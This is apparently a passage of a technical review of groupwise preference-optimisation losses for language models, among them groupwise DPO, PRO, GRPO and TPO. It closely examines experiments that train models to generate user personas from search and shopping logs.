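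| All-Pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| Margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |

Without the term, all four group losses improved the model for the first 200 or 300 steps but had ruined it by step 1,139. The log-ratios of the good outputs fell substantially in these runs, and adding the term largely prevented this. Pairwise DPO on random pairs hardly suffered without the term, possibly because the group losses push good and bad outputs apart harder and more consistently. Even with the term, the group losses opened wider gaps between good and bad outputs than pairwise DPO did at the same β.

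Gemma 3 4B, which began at 27.9, showed the same pattern. With the group losses, its final averages ranged from 8.6 to 17.5 without the term and from 28.9 to 30.3 when the term was added. With pairwise DPO, the average here also fell below the starting point, to 24.1, but reached 31.3 with the term. In on-policy training of Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, the term improved the best checkpoint by 0.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the loss.

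These results strongly support some protection against falling likelihood, but they give weaker support for this particular remedy. Leng and colleagues tested the offline losses without the term only at β = 2, where the preference loss keeps changing the policy for longest, and they tried no weights between 0 and 1. Their offline candidates also came from 16 models, some much stronger than the one in training, so the term taught the policy to imitate better models. Supervised training on the good outputs alone raised Olmo's average to 42.7. Choi and colleagues' candidates come from the starting model, so there is less to gain from imitating them.

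### Proximalized preference optimisation

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a part of the DPO loss that is usually hidden. Averaged over all possible pairs of outputs, the pairwise loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

−β · average of s(y) · log π(y|x) + ½ · average of D(βΔ(y₁) − βΔ(y₂))

Here s(y) is the probability that a judge prefers y to a randomly drawn output, minus one half, and

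D(z) = −½ · log sigmoid(z) − ½ · log sigmoid(−z)

The first term raises the probability of outputs that judges tend to prefer and lowers the probability of the rest. The second, the regulariser, is smallest when the log-ratios are equal. Because it uses no preference labels, it can be applied to every output the model could write, and doing so keeps the policy close to the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the two labelled outputs, where it depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Guo and colleagues conclude that this shortcut leaves absolute probabilities undetermined. The first term doesn't determine them either, because the values of s add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every log-ratio leaves the term unchanged.

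Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), restores the missing part cheaply. It treats all unlabelled outputs as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled outputs. This combined output has nearly all the probability both before and after training, so its log-ratio is almost exactly zero, and Guo and colleagues simply set it to zero. For a group with numerical scores, the loss becomes

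loss = −β · average of sᵢ · log π(yᵢ|x) + κ · [Σᵢ D(βΔᵢ) + Σ over pairs of D(βΔᵢ − βΔⱼ)]

where sᵢ is now the candidate's score minus the group mean and κ is the strength of the regulariser. The same form handles single outputs labelled good or bad, and a closely related one handles pairs.

The sum of D(βΔᵢ) fixes the overall level of the log-ratios. At the minimum of the loss, a candidate with exactly the average score keeps its probability, as candidate 3 would in the worked example, while better candidates gain probability and worse ones lose it. D is much like a rounded version of Choi and colleagues' penalty. It grows in proportion to |Δ| when the log-ratio is large but is nearly flat around zero, so it does not block small changes. The pair terms, however, resist wider gaps between candidates.

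Because the slope of D is bounded, large scores can overpower a weak regulariser. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss has a minimum if the regulariser is strong enough. In a test with good and bad labels, they discarded 99% of the good examples from a dialogue dataset, and the trained model's win rate was 5.6% at the default regulariser strength of 2.5 and 57.2% at 17.5. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, because β changes how quickly the regulariser's force builds up but not its maximum relative to the first term.

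In the experiment with scalar scores, a Mistral-7B model was trained on all four rated responses per prompt in UltraFeedback. PRO averaged 39.1 over six benchmarks, compared with 38.4 for NCA and 31.2 before training. Nearly all of the difference between PRO and NCA comes from TruthfulQA, where PRO scored 49.5 and NCA 45.8. The top-rated responses kept positive log-ratios under both methods. The experiment did not include InfoNCA, so it gives no direct evidence that PRO improves on a groupwise softmax loss.

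### What suits graded scores

The likelihood term fits graded scores least well because it needs a set of outputs labelled good. Labelling the top half of each group good has the drawback already noted for losses that split groups in two. It would also raise the probability of the two best candidates in a group of four, even if all four were poor.

Weighting the term by q avoids the cut-off. But with Leng and colleagues' λ of 1 and Choi and colleagues' β of 0.5, the combined gradient coefficients at the start of training would be −0.63, −0.31, −0.13 and +0.07. Training would raise the probability of three of the four candidates and would mostly be imitation. A much smaller λ would preserve more of the contrast, but it still wouldn't set a stopping point.

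NCA is the most natural replacement for the groupwise loss. It uses the same target distribution, including one built from standardised rewards, and fixes the level of the implicit rewards without changing the gaps between them at the minimum. The evidence for it is strongest in reasoning tasks, where good outputs are rare and the model benefits from staying close to them. PRO is more attractive when a given score gap represents the same difference in quality on every prompt, because it subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The regulariser's strength then has to be set to suit the scale of the scores.

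Choi and colleagues' penalty works with any scores and is the easiest to add, but it needs a small λ to avoid flattening the preferences it is meant to protect. With any of these remedies, recording the log-ratio of each group's best candidate during training is useful, because the groupwise loss can fall whether that candidate is becoming more or less likely.

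## Offline training and resampling of candidate groups

Choi and colleagues sample and score every candidate before training begins, and training then reads from this fixed pool.

Before training:

1. For each prompt, sample n = 8 candidates from the starting model.
2. Discard any candidate that does not follow the required format, and score the rest.
3. Run the reference model on each candidate and store its log-probability, averaged over tokens.

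During training:

4. Take one prompt and draw G = 4 candidates from its pool at random.
5. Standardise their four scores and apply the softmax to get q.
6. Run the policy on the four candidates, subtract the stored log-probabilities to get the log-ratios, and compute the loss.
7. Update the policy and return to step 4 with the next prompt.

Step 3 only saves time, because the frozen reference model would give the same numbers at every update. Choi and colleagues test the policy on 200 validation users every 100 updates and keep the version that scores best.

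### What offline training saves and loses

Steps 4 to 7 involve no sampling or scoring. Scoring the persona models' outputs requires many judgements. On the search-log dataset, an output contains about five personas, each with a label and three descriptions in the published examples. The judge assesses how well each label fits the evidence and whether the label and each description are true, which makes about 25 judgements per output. A pool of eight outputs for each of 500 users therefore needs about 100,000.

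For a single short run, however, the fixed pool saves little or no sampling. The selected checkpoints came after 600 to 1,600 updates, and drawing four fresh outputs at each update would have taken 2,400 to 6,400 outputs, compared with at most 4,000 in the pool. The pool saves more when runs are longer or there are several. The planned 30 passes over the data would have used 60,000 fresh outputs, and runs that try another β or another weighting of the reward components can reuse the same outputs and scores. Offline sampling is also simpler to run, because a fast inference program can generate the whole pool in parallel.

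However, training gives no feedback on outputs that the starting model rarely wrote but the changed policy now prefers. If the policy drifts towards a new kind of persona label that the judge would mark down, the pool contains no example of it. Something similar happened with formatting in Choi and colleagues' longer runs, where some models began to produce outputs that the program could not parse. The researchers stopped training once these exceeded 5% of validation outputs. They had removed malformed candidates from the pool, so the loss did not penalise such outputs. Fresh sampling would have produced examples of these failures as they emerged, although the scorer would then have needed a way to penalise them.

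### Seventy groups from eight scores

There are 70 ways to choose four candidates from eight. Each candidate appears in 35 of these groups and each pair in 15. One malformed candidate reduces the number of groups to 35, and three reduce it to five.

Choi and colleagues write that redrawing the groups "further enriches the comparative signal", but they report no run without redrawing. It also had little opportunity to improve the checkpoints they selected. Each update used one of the 500 prompts, so each prompt had been used only about one to three times when those checkpoints were saved. Using a prompt once draws four of its eight candidates and compares six of the 28 pairs. After three uses, seven candidates have been drawn on average, and about half the pairs have been compared.

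Redrawing also adds no scores. If the judge has overrated one candidate, the error appears in all 35 groups that contain it. How redrawing affects the targets depends on how the method prepares the scores. With raw rewards and a fixed target temperature α, the target odds between candidates i and j are exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/α) in every group that contains both, whatever the other two candidates are. One set of log-ratios can then match all 70 targets, and the same set also minimises the loss on all eight candidates together. Drawing four at a time therefore saves memory and computation without changing what the policy eventually learns.

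With standardised rewards, the odds depend on the rest of the group. The table compares two groups that both contain candidates scoring 0.80 and 0.70. The fixed temperature of 0.187 equals the first group's standard deviation, so both methods give that group the same target.

| | q for 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | q for 0.80, 0.75, 0.72, 0.70 | Odds of 0.80 against 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards, α = 0.187 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 | 1.7 in both |
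| Standardised rewards | 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 | 1.7, then 14 |

In the second group, the 0.02 gap between 0.72 and 0.70 gives odds of 1.7, the same as the 0.10 gap in the first group.

How often this happens depends on the pool. Suppose the eight scores are 0.80, 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Of the 15 groups that contain both 0.80 and 0.70, twelve give odds between 1.6 and 2.5, two give about 4, and one gives 14. Most groups therefore give similar odds, but the few whose scores are close together give a much stronger preference.

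No policy can match all these targets. The gradient for a candidate, averaged over the 70 groups, is zero when its predicted share equals its target share on average across the groups that contain it. A policy can satisfy that condition for all eight candidates and still miss the target in almost every group. When it does, drawing the first group in the table narrows the gap between 0.80 and 0.70, and drawing the second widens it. The updates therefore never shrink to zero, and the policy keeps fluctuating around the average until the learning rate falls.

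This can be useful if the scorer is accurate. A tight group of good candidates trains the policy to distinguish very good candidates from good ones, a difference that nearly vanishes when a poor candidate widens the spread of scores. Redrawing also limits the effect of an outlier. If the lowest score in the pool of eight were 0 instead of 0.30, standardising once over the whole pool would cut the odds of 0.80 against 0.70 from 1.8 to 1.5 in every group. Standardising by group would change them only in the five of 15 groups that contain the outlier.

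If the judge is noisy, the tight groups amplify its errors, so standardising over the pool is safer. To see which effect dominates, one could train on the same pools in three ways: with scores standardised by group, with scores standardised over the pool, and with all eight candidates in every update.

### Choosing groups for their spread

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPOGW*, select which candidate groups to train on. They train a language model to write workflows, which are short programs that answer a question through a series of calls to another model. Running a workflow requires executing code and calling an outside service. Either can fail or hang, which would halt a training run that depended on it, so they collect all the outputs and scores before each round of training.

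For each question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generates 16 workflows, GPT-4o-mini runs them, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. The researchers then form all 120 possible groups of 14 workflows, keep the groups with the highest score variance, and trim each to its four best and four worst workflows. They train on these groups, sample again from the new model, and repeat the cycle three times. The loss is an offline form of GRPO rather than a softmax target, but it also standardises the scores within each group.

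The 120 combinations overlap heavily, since any two groups of 14 share at least 12 workflows. If all 16 scores differ, trimming leaves at most 45 distinct groups, and the four workflows in the middle of the ranking appear in none of them. Selecting by variance narrows the choice further, because the groups with the highest variance tend to leave out two middling workflows, and trimming reduces most of these groups to the same eight workflows.

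On all five benchmarks, Cui and colleagues' method scored higher than ScoreFlow, an earlier method that trains on pairs of workflows with a version of DPO. It scored 62.3 against 60.0 on competition mathematics, 96.2 against 95.1 on the programming test HumanEval, and 82.6 against 81.3 on average. The two methods also differ in the loss, the data and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the 1.3-point average lead does not isolate the effect of training on groups.

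The tests on the selection of groups bear more directly on resampling:

| Training groups | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| No training | 93.4 |
| Drawn at random | 93.4 |
| Drawn at random, after filtering out poor groups | 94.9 |
| Highest variance | 95.7 |
| Highest variance, trimmed to the extremes | 96.2 |

Training on random groups did not change the model's score, and nearly all the benefit came from removing groups with little contrast. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each one accounts for at least 0.6 points. The 2.8-point gap between the first and last rows therefore corresponds to only a few problems, and the half-point gain from trimming to less than one.

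Cui and colleagues also varied the group size and found that groups of eight worked better than smaller or larger ones. Performance peaked at a dataset size of 100 and fell beyond it. The choice of reference model mattered about as much as the choice of groups. Penalising distance from the original model gave 94.4, slightly worse than the 94.9 with no penalty. Penalising distance from the previous round's checkpoint instead gave 95.4, and applying that penalty only to workflows with above-average scores gave 96.2.

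Selecting groups by variance also reduces the conflict between targets in groupwise DPO. In the pool of eight scores above, dropping the three groups with a standard deviation below 0.08 leaves the odds for the pair 0.80 and 0.70 between 1.6 and 2.5. Keeping only the highest and lowest scores is less suitable because it discards the middle candidates.

### GRPO and the need for fresh samples

On-policy training repeatedly samples outputs from the current policy. GRPO, the standard on-policy method for reasoning models, updates the policy on each group of outputs, then discards the group and samples a new one.

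The quantity GRPO maximises is an average over all the tokens in the group:

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the output's standardised reward, called the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the output. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around one, so once the probability of a token in a good output has risen by a fraction ε, raising it further does not improve the objective. This discourages large changes to the policy when it is updated several times on the same batch. GRPO needs recent samples because its updates estimate how changing the current policy would affect the average reward of its own outputs, and old outputs come from a different policy.

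Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's first step on a fresh batch is a step towards an implicit target distribution, the softmax of the standardised rewards, which is also the q of groupwise DPO. The two methods reduce the KL divergence in different directions. The first GRPO step reduces KL(p ‖ q), while the groupwise loss reduces KL(q ‖ p). This is why, in the worked example, GRPO pushes hardest on the worst candidate and the groupwise loss pushes hardest on the best.

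Qu and colleagues then replace the GRPO loss with one that fits the softmax target directly. One version has the gradient p − q, with log-ratios measured against the policy that generated the current batch. It amounts to groupwise DPO with β = 1, fresh candidates and a reference model that moves with the policy. They compared this version with three policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, using the same target temperature for both methods in each comparison. Of 15 comparisons across logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, it had the higher average accuracy in 13, and in all 15 it was more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. Performance fell sharply when they kept the target but only imitated the candidates in proportion to their target shares, without subtracting p.

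A moving reference model changes where training ends, because each on-policy round starts from the result of the last, while the offline loss has a fixed minimum. Qu and colleagues show that t exact rounds at a fixed temperature τ lead to a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(t · r/τ), where π₀ is the starting model. Comparing this policy with the optimum of the offline loss shows that ten rounds with β = 1 have the same ideal end point as one offline run with β = 0.1. With more rounds, the policy approaches one that produces only the highest-scoring output, unless a penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

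### Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour's method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO), also fits a target by cross-entropy on fresh samples, but it builds the two distributions from probabilities instead of log-ratios. Let p_old be the old policy's probabilities for the sampled candidates, rescaled to add up to one within the group. With u for the standardised reward and a temperature of 1, the target is

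qᵢ = p_oldᵢ · exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ p_oldⱼ · exp(uⱼ)

The predicted distribution is the current policy's probabilities, rescaled in the same way. The table shows the effect on the worked example if the old policy had been most likely to write the worst candidate. The last column gives the coefficients of the groupwise loss with β = 1.

| Reward score | Share under the old policy | TPO target | TPO gradient at the start | Groupwise gradient at the start |
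|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.188 | −0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.137 | −0.043 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.004 | +0.078 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.08 | +0.321 | +0.215 |

The TPO target gives the second-best candidate a larger share than the best because it was more likely under the old policy. Both losses still lead to the same relative changes. When TPO matches its target, the odds of the best candidate against the worst have grown by a factor of about 14, the same factor as in groupwise DPO with β = 1 and the old policy as the reference model. During training, however, TPO gives more weight to candidates that were likely under the old policy. With long outputs this weighting could become extreme, since two texts of 500 tokens can easily differ by 20 in total log-probability, which makes one almost 500 million times likelier than the other. The prediction and the target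 would then both put nearly all their probability on one candidate, leaving little to learn. Groupwise DPO avoids this because its log-ratios all start at zero.

When Kaddour removed p_old from the target, the error rate on sequences of ten symbols rose from 7.4% to above 99%. Groupwise DPO's target also leaves out the old probabilities, but this result is not evidence against it, because groupwise DPO includes the reference model in its predicted distribution. The ablated method has neither an old model nor a reference model in its target or its predicted distribution.

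TPO outperformed GRPO most clearly when success was rare. A small transformer learned to copy sequences in reverse order, made eight attempts per prompt, and received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. The table shows the percentage of wrong sequences at the end of training.

| Sequence length | TPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 27.6 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 50.4 |

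The tests compared TPO and GRPO only on small language models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, with 16 attempts per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TPO learned faster at first, but both methods ended at about 85% to 87%. On graph-colouring puzzles, TPO reached about 0.96 with both models, while GRPO reached 0.81 with one and stayed near zero for 300 steps with the other. The puzzle scores come from the training prompts, so they show how well each method learned the task more than how well the skill carried over to new puzzles.

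Kaddour varied the number of passes over each batch from one to 16 before sampling a new one. TPO's final error stayed below 2.3% at every setting, while GRPO's was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with 16. A fixed target seems to make reuse safer because the updates shrink as the policy approaches it, whereas GRPO's gradient remained sizeable after its error had levelled off. This favours target-matching losses for stored data, but reusing a batch 16 times before replacing it is a much milder test than training on a pool that never changes.

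A related method, *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026), uses the softmax only to set the size of each update. It replaces GRPO's advantage with G · qᵢ − 1, where q is a softmax of the raw rewards at a fixed temperature. Apart from a constant factor, these values equal the weights of the groupwise loss at its first step, before p has changed. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with two kinds of reward, an exact check of the answer and a graded measure of its similarity to a reference answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

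| Reward | Method | GSM8K | Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | GRPO | 73.5 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Exact check | SoftmaxGRPO | 75.8 | 58.1 | 51.8 |
| Similarity | GRPO | 64.0 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
| Similarity | SoftmaxGRPO | 71.0 | 48.4 | 39.7 |

The softmax helped more with the graded reward on all three tasks. Since Hernandez and colleagues also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, part of the gain may come from that change. That explanation is consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that the division does the most harm when scores are fractional.

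### How often to refresh the samples

None of these comparisons tests a fixed pool against fresh samples under the same loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for pairwise DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, scored by an exact check, and on ordinary user requests, scored by the reward model Athene-RM-8B. A separate copy of the model generated the outputs, and the runs differed in how often this copy received the policy's latest weights. Offline DPO never updated the copy, while fully online DPO updated it at every step. The first two columns of results give accuracy, and the other two give scores from a GPT-4 judge.

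| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
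| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On Math500 and AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO achieved only about half the improvement of online DPO, but occasionally refreshing the generator recovered nearly all the rest. On mathematics, a generator up to 100 steps out of date did as well as one kept current, but on user requests that interval was too unstable. The age of the samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. A groupwise method could therefore stay mostly offline and rebuild its candidate pools a few times during training, much as Cui and colleagues do.

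Two things may inflate the gap. First, some of Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generator, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Second, on user requests, outputs grew longer during online training because the reward model tends to score longer outputs higher. The researchers corrected for length when they selected checkpoints, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for it.

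Fresh samples do not always work better than a fixed dataset. *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with the language model EuroLLM-9B. Offline training improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held that level, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. The paper's explanation is that online training keeps optimising against the reward model's scores and so learns to exploit its biases, whereas a fixed dataset limits this. The effect is small and the explanation is untested, but the risk also applies to persona models, since a language model judge supplies much of their reward. A policy that keeps generating new samples has many more chances to find descriptions that the judge overrates.

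### What a direct test would need

Choi and colleagues name GRPO-style online training as something still to explore. Comparing their method with GRPO would not settle whether fresh samples help, because the loss would change as well. A cleaner experiment would use the groupwise loss throughout, with the same starting model, prompts, scorer, β and group size, and vary only the source of the candidates:

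| Run | Source of the four candidates | What it would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Eight outputs per prompt from the starting model | Baseline |
| Larger offline supply | New outputs from the starting model at every update | The effect of more scored outputs |
| Periodic refresh | A new pool from the current policy every 100 updates | The effect of moderately recent samples |
| On-policy | New outputs from the current policy at every update | The effect of fully current samples |

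The second run matters because on-policy training also uses more distinct outputs. Without that run, a gain from more data would look like a gain from current data. The reference model should stay fixed in all four runs, since changing it changes the optimum. Further runs could update the reference during training.

The runs should also cover several learning rates and random seeds, and should compare models at equal KL divergence from the starting model as well as after equal numbers of updates. Otherwise, a method that only moves the policy faster will look better, as happened with ranks and standardised rewards. The final evaluation needs a judge that was not used in training, which Choi and colleagues already have for their test set. The experiment is feasible at their scale, since a run of 900 updates with four new outputs each would need 3,600 outputs and about 90,000 judgements, slightly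 fewer than the original pool.

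## The experiments on generating user personas

Choi and colleagues, of Emory University and the South Korean internet company Naver, developed their version of groupwise DPO to train models to write personas from several weeks of a person's searches, views and purchases. A persona is a short description of the person's habits and interests, which a search or shopping service could use to decide what to show them next.

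### From a log to a set of personas

A separate model, Gemma3-12B, first condenses each day's log into "intent memories", each covering one thing the user was looking for. In a published example, twelve web searches from one day become seven memories, including one about French bulldog videos and one about kitchen canisters.

The persona model then reads all the memories from a period of two or four weeks and sorts them into groups. Each persona consists of a label, a few supporting descriptions and a list of the memories it is based on. On the largest dataset, an average user's 291 log entries become 84 memories and then about five personas. Before training, one of the models labelled a user a "practical homemaker and household manager" based on seven memories. After training, it kept five of those memories and changed the label to "household shopper with frequent Costco use".

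User personas suit graded scores because they can be partly right in several ways. A persona may lump unrelated memories together, or fit its memories but go beyond what they show about the person. A set of personas may be accurate but leave out half of what the user did. Fixing one fault can worsen another, since a broader persona covers more memories but describes each less well.

An earlier paper, *LettinGo* (2025), argues that a good user profile has no predefined ground truth. It therefore judges a profile by whether a recommendation model given the profile correctly predicts the user's opinion of an item, rather than by the text itself. It then trains with pairwise DPO, using profiles that led to right predictions as preferred outputs and those that led to wrong ones as rejected outputs. All of a user's successful profiles count as equally good, and a user whose profiles all succeed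 provides no training pairs.

### The reward

Choi and colleagues score the personas directly. Each persona gets four scores:

- **Cohesion** measures whether the supporting memories belong together. An embedding model turns each memory into a vector, and the cosine similarity between vectors measures how alike two memories are. The score is (μ_in − 0.5σ_in) + (μ_in − μ_cross), where μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within the group, and μ_cross is the mean similarity to memories outside it.
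- **Alignment** is the share of the supporting memories that, according to a judge model, really support the label. A persona about organising household storage scored 0.14 because six of its seven memories were about travel.
- **Truthfulness** is the judge's rating of whether the evidence supports the text, with half the weight on the label and half on the average for the descriptions. The judge's instructions penalise any inference or generalisation without explicit support in the memories.
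- **Size** is 1 for a persona with 3 to 20 memories. It falls to 0.75 for two memories and 0 for one, and declines in a similar way above 20.

A fifth score, coverage, applies to the whole output. It is the share of the user's memories that appear in at least one persona, and any share of 0.7 or more counts as 1. Two weighted averages combine the scores:

persona reward = 0.9 · (cohesion + alignment + truthfulness)/3 + 0.1 · size

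output reward = 0.9 · (average persona reward) + 0.1 · coverage

Suppose a persona has six memories with a mean similarity to one another of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a mean similarity to the other memories of 0.45. Its cohesion is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. If five of the six memories support the label, alignment is 0.83. With truthfulness at 0.75 and size at 1, the persona reward is 0.785. If all the user's personas have this reward and together cover 60% of the memories, the output reward is 0.77. With 70% coverage, it would be 0.81.

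Multiplying out the weights gives 0.27 for each of the three quality scores, 0.09 for size and 0.10 for coverage. But groupwise DPO standardises the totals within each group, so a component's influence on the target also depends on how much it varies among the candidates. If truthfulness varies twice as much as alignment, it has about twice the influence despite having the same weight. Choi and colleagues do not report how much each component varies.

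Averaging over personas also rewards leaving out the weak ones. Suppose three personas have rewards of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. Dropping the third raises the average from 0.75 to 0.825, which adds 0.068 to the output reward. Even if coverage falls from above 0.7 to 0.5, that subtracts only 0.05. The results include neither coverage nor the number of personas before training, so they do not show whether the models learned to leave out weak personas.

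### The design

The experiments used three datasets, each with 500 training users, 200 validation users and 300 test users.

| Dataset | Contents | History the model sees | Items to rank in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service log | Searches and clicks on a large Korean online platform | Two weeks | 44,414 documents |
| MerRec | Views, likes and purchases on a shopping platform | Four weeks | 6,276 products |
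| AOL | Web searches from 2006 | Four weeks | 4,594 search queries |

Choi and colleagues trained Gemma3-12B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B on the first two datasets, and only Gemma3-27B on AOL. Qwen3-30B judged alignment and truthfulness for the training rewards and on the validation users. GPT-5.1, a stronger model from a different company, judged the test outputs.

The main test measure, quality, is the average of cohesion, alignment and truthfulness. The other measure is Hit@100, which tests whether the personas help predict what users do next. An embedding model ranks every item in the pool by its relevance to a persona's text. The persona scores a hit if the top 100 include something the user interacted with in the following week. Hit@100 averages these hits over each user's personas and then over users. On the service log, the top 100 are only 0.2% of the pool.

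### Results

Training improved both measures for every model on both datasets.

| Model | Service log: quality | Service log: Hit@100 | MerRec: quality | MerRec: Hit@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.58 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
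| Gemma3-27B | 0.67 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

Gemma3-27B had the largest gain in Hit@100, from 0.50 to 0.74. On the service log, the other three models gained between 0.09 and 0.14. Before training, Gemma3-27B had the lowest Hit@100 of the four on both datasets, although its quality score was the second highest. Choi and colleagues conclude that persona quality is closely tied to usefulness. Quality and usefulness rose together during training, but among the untrained models, higher quality scores did not correspond to better predictions.

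The trained Gemma3-27B also beat much larger untrained models that received the same prompt. The table includes two versions of PersonaX, an earlier method that clusters the memories by their embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster. Choi and colleagues adapted it to their data, using the untrained Gemma3-27B as the language model.

| Model | Truthfulness: service log | MerRec | AOL | Hit@100: service log | MerRec | AOL |
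|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PersonaX, one summary per cluster | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PersonaX, repeated revision | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
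| Gemma3-27B after training | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The trained model's lead in quality comes from truthfulness and cohesion, but Claude 4.5 had higher alignment on all three datasets. The comparison shows that size alone does not produce outputs that meet these criteria, but it is unfair to the larger models, which were not given the criteria. A fairer test would include the judge's instructions in their prompts.

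On MerRec, PersonaX scored 0.75 in Hit@100 without any training, almost matching the trained model's 0.77. The same base model scored only 0.57 when it did the grouping itself, so on this dataset a standard clustering algorithm was enough to get most of the gain in Hit@100. The trained model still ranked the right products much higher. Its mean average precision over the top 100, which gives more credit for hits near the top, was 0.156, against 0.088 for PersonaX.

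As another baseline, ranking items with individual memories instead of personas gave a Hit@100 of 0.66 on the service log, 0.79 on MerRec and 0.64 on AOL. On the service log, the untrained Gemma3-27B therefore lost predictive information when it turned memories into personas, and training more than made up for the loss.

In the published examples, the personas became more specific. One changed from "enthusiastic sports fan" to "sports spectator mainly focused on tennis and baseball", and its descriptions now named Novak Djokovic, Carlos Alcaraz and the Australian Open. A "dedicated auto enthusiast" became a "Honda Civic enthusiast". Specific names make a text easier to match with documents and products, and a judge that penalises generalisation favours them. This could explain much of the rise in Hit@100, although a handful of examples cannot establish it. The more specific personas may also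 reveal less about a person's way of life or values. The prompt asks for these and not just a topic, but none of the five scores measures them.

### Removing one reward at a time

To see what each quality score contributed, Choi and colleagues retrained Gemma3-27B on the service log with one of them removed from the reward.

| Reward | Cohesion | Alignment | Truthfulness | Quality | Hit@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
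| Full | 0.455 | 0.961 | 0.893 | 0.769 | 0.737 |
| Without alignment | 0.457 | 0.929 | 0.876 | 0.754 | 0.724 |
| Without cohesion | 0.469 | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.765 | 0.688 |
| Without truthfulness | 0.483 | 0.965 | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.726 |

The scores overlap heavily. Without the truthfulness reward, the model still scored 0.840 on truthfulness, well above Claude 4.5's 0.769. Measured cohesion was lowest with the full reward. Removing the cohesion reward raised it slightly and hardly changed quality, but caused by far the largest fall in Hit@100, from 0.737 to 0.688.

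Choi and colleagues suggest that the alignment reward already produces cohesive groups, and that the embedding-based cohesion reward adds a structural signal that helps the model choose between possible groupings. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the results, because better groups should raise measured cohesion, which uses the same formula as the reward. Perhaps the cohesion reward changed which interests the model wrote about.

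The falls of 0.013 without alignment and 0.011 without truthfulness could also easily be due to chance. With 300 test users, the standard error of a Hit@100 average near 0.7 can be as large as 0.026, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The fall of 0.049 without cohesion is harder to dismiss, but a second run with a different random seed is needed to check it. The rise from 0.50 to 0.74 is far too large for the choice of test users to explain.

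### How much data, and when to stop

Choi and colleagues also trained on 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 users from the service log. Validation scores improved noticeably up to 500 users but little from 500 to 1,000, so they used 500 for every dataset.

Each of these runs ended when it reached the limit of 5% unparseable validation outputs. That limit is fairly generous, since some outputs fail only because they are cut off for length. Choi and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by Qwen3-30B's validation scores, which favours any habit that this judge overrates. The paper does not explain how unparseable outputs count towards the averages. If they were left out, a model could fail on up to one user in twenty without any effect on its score.

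### How far to trust the measures

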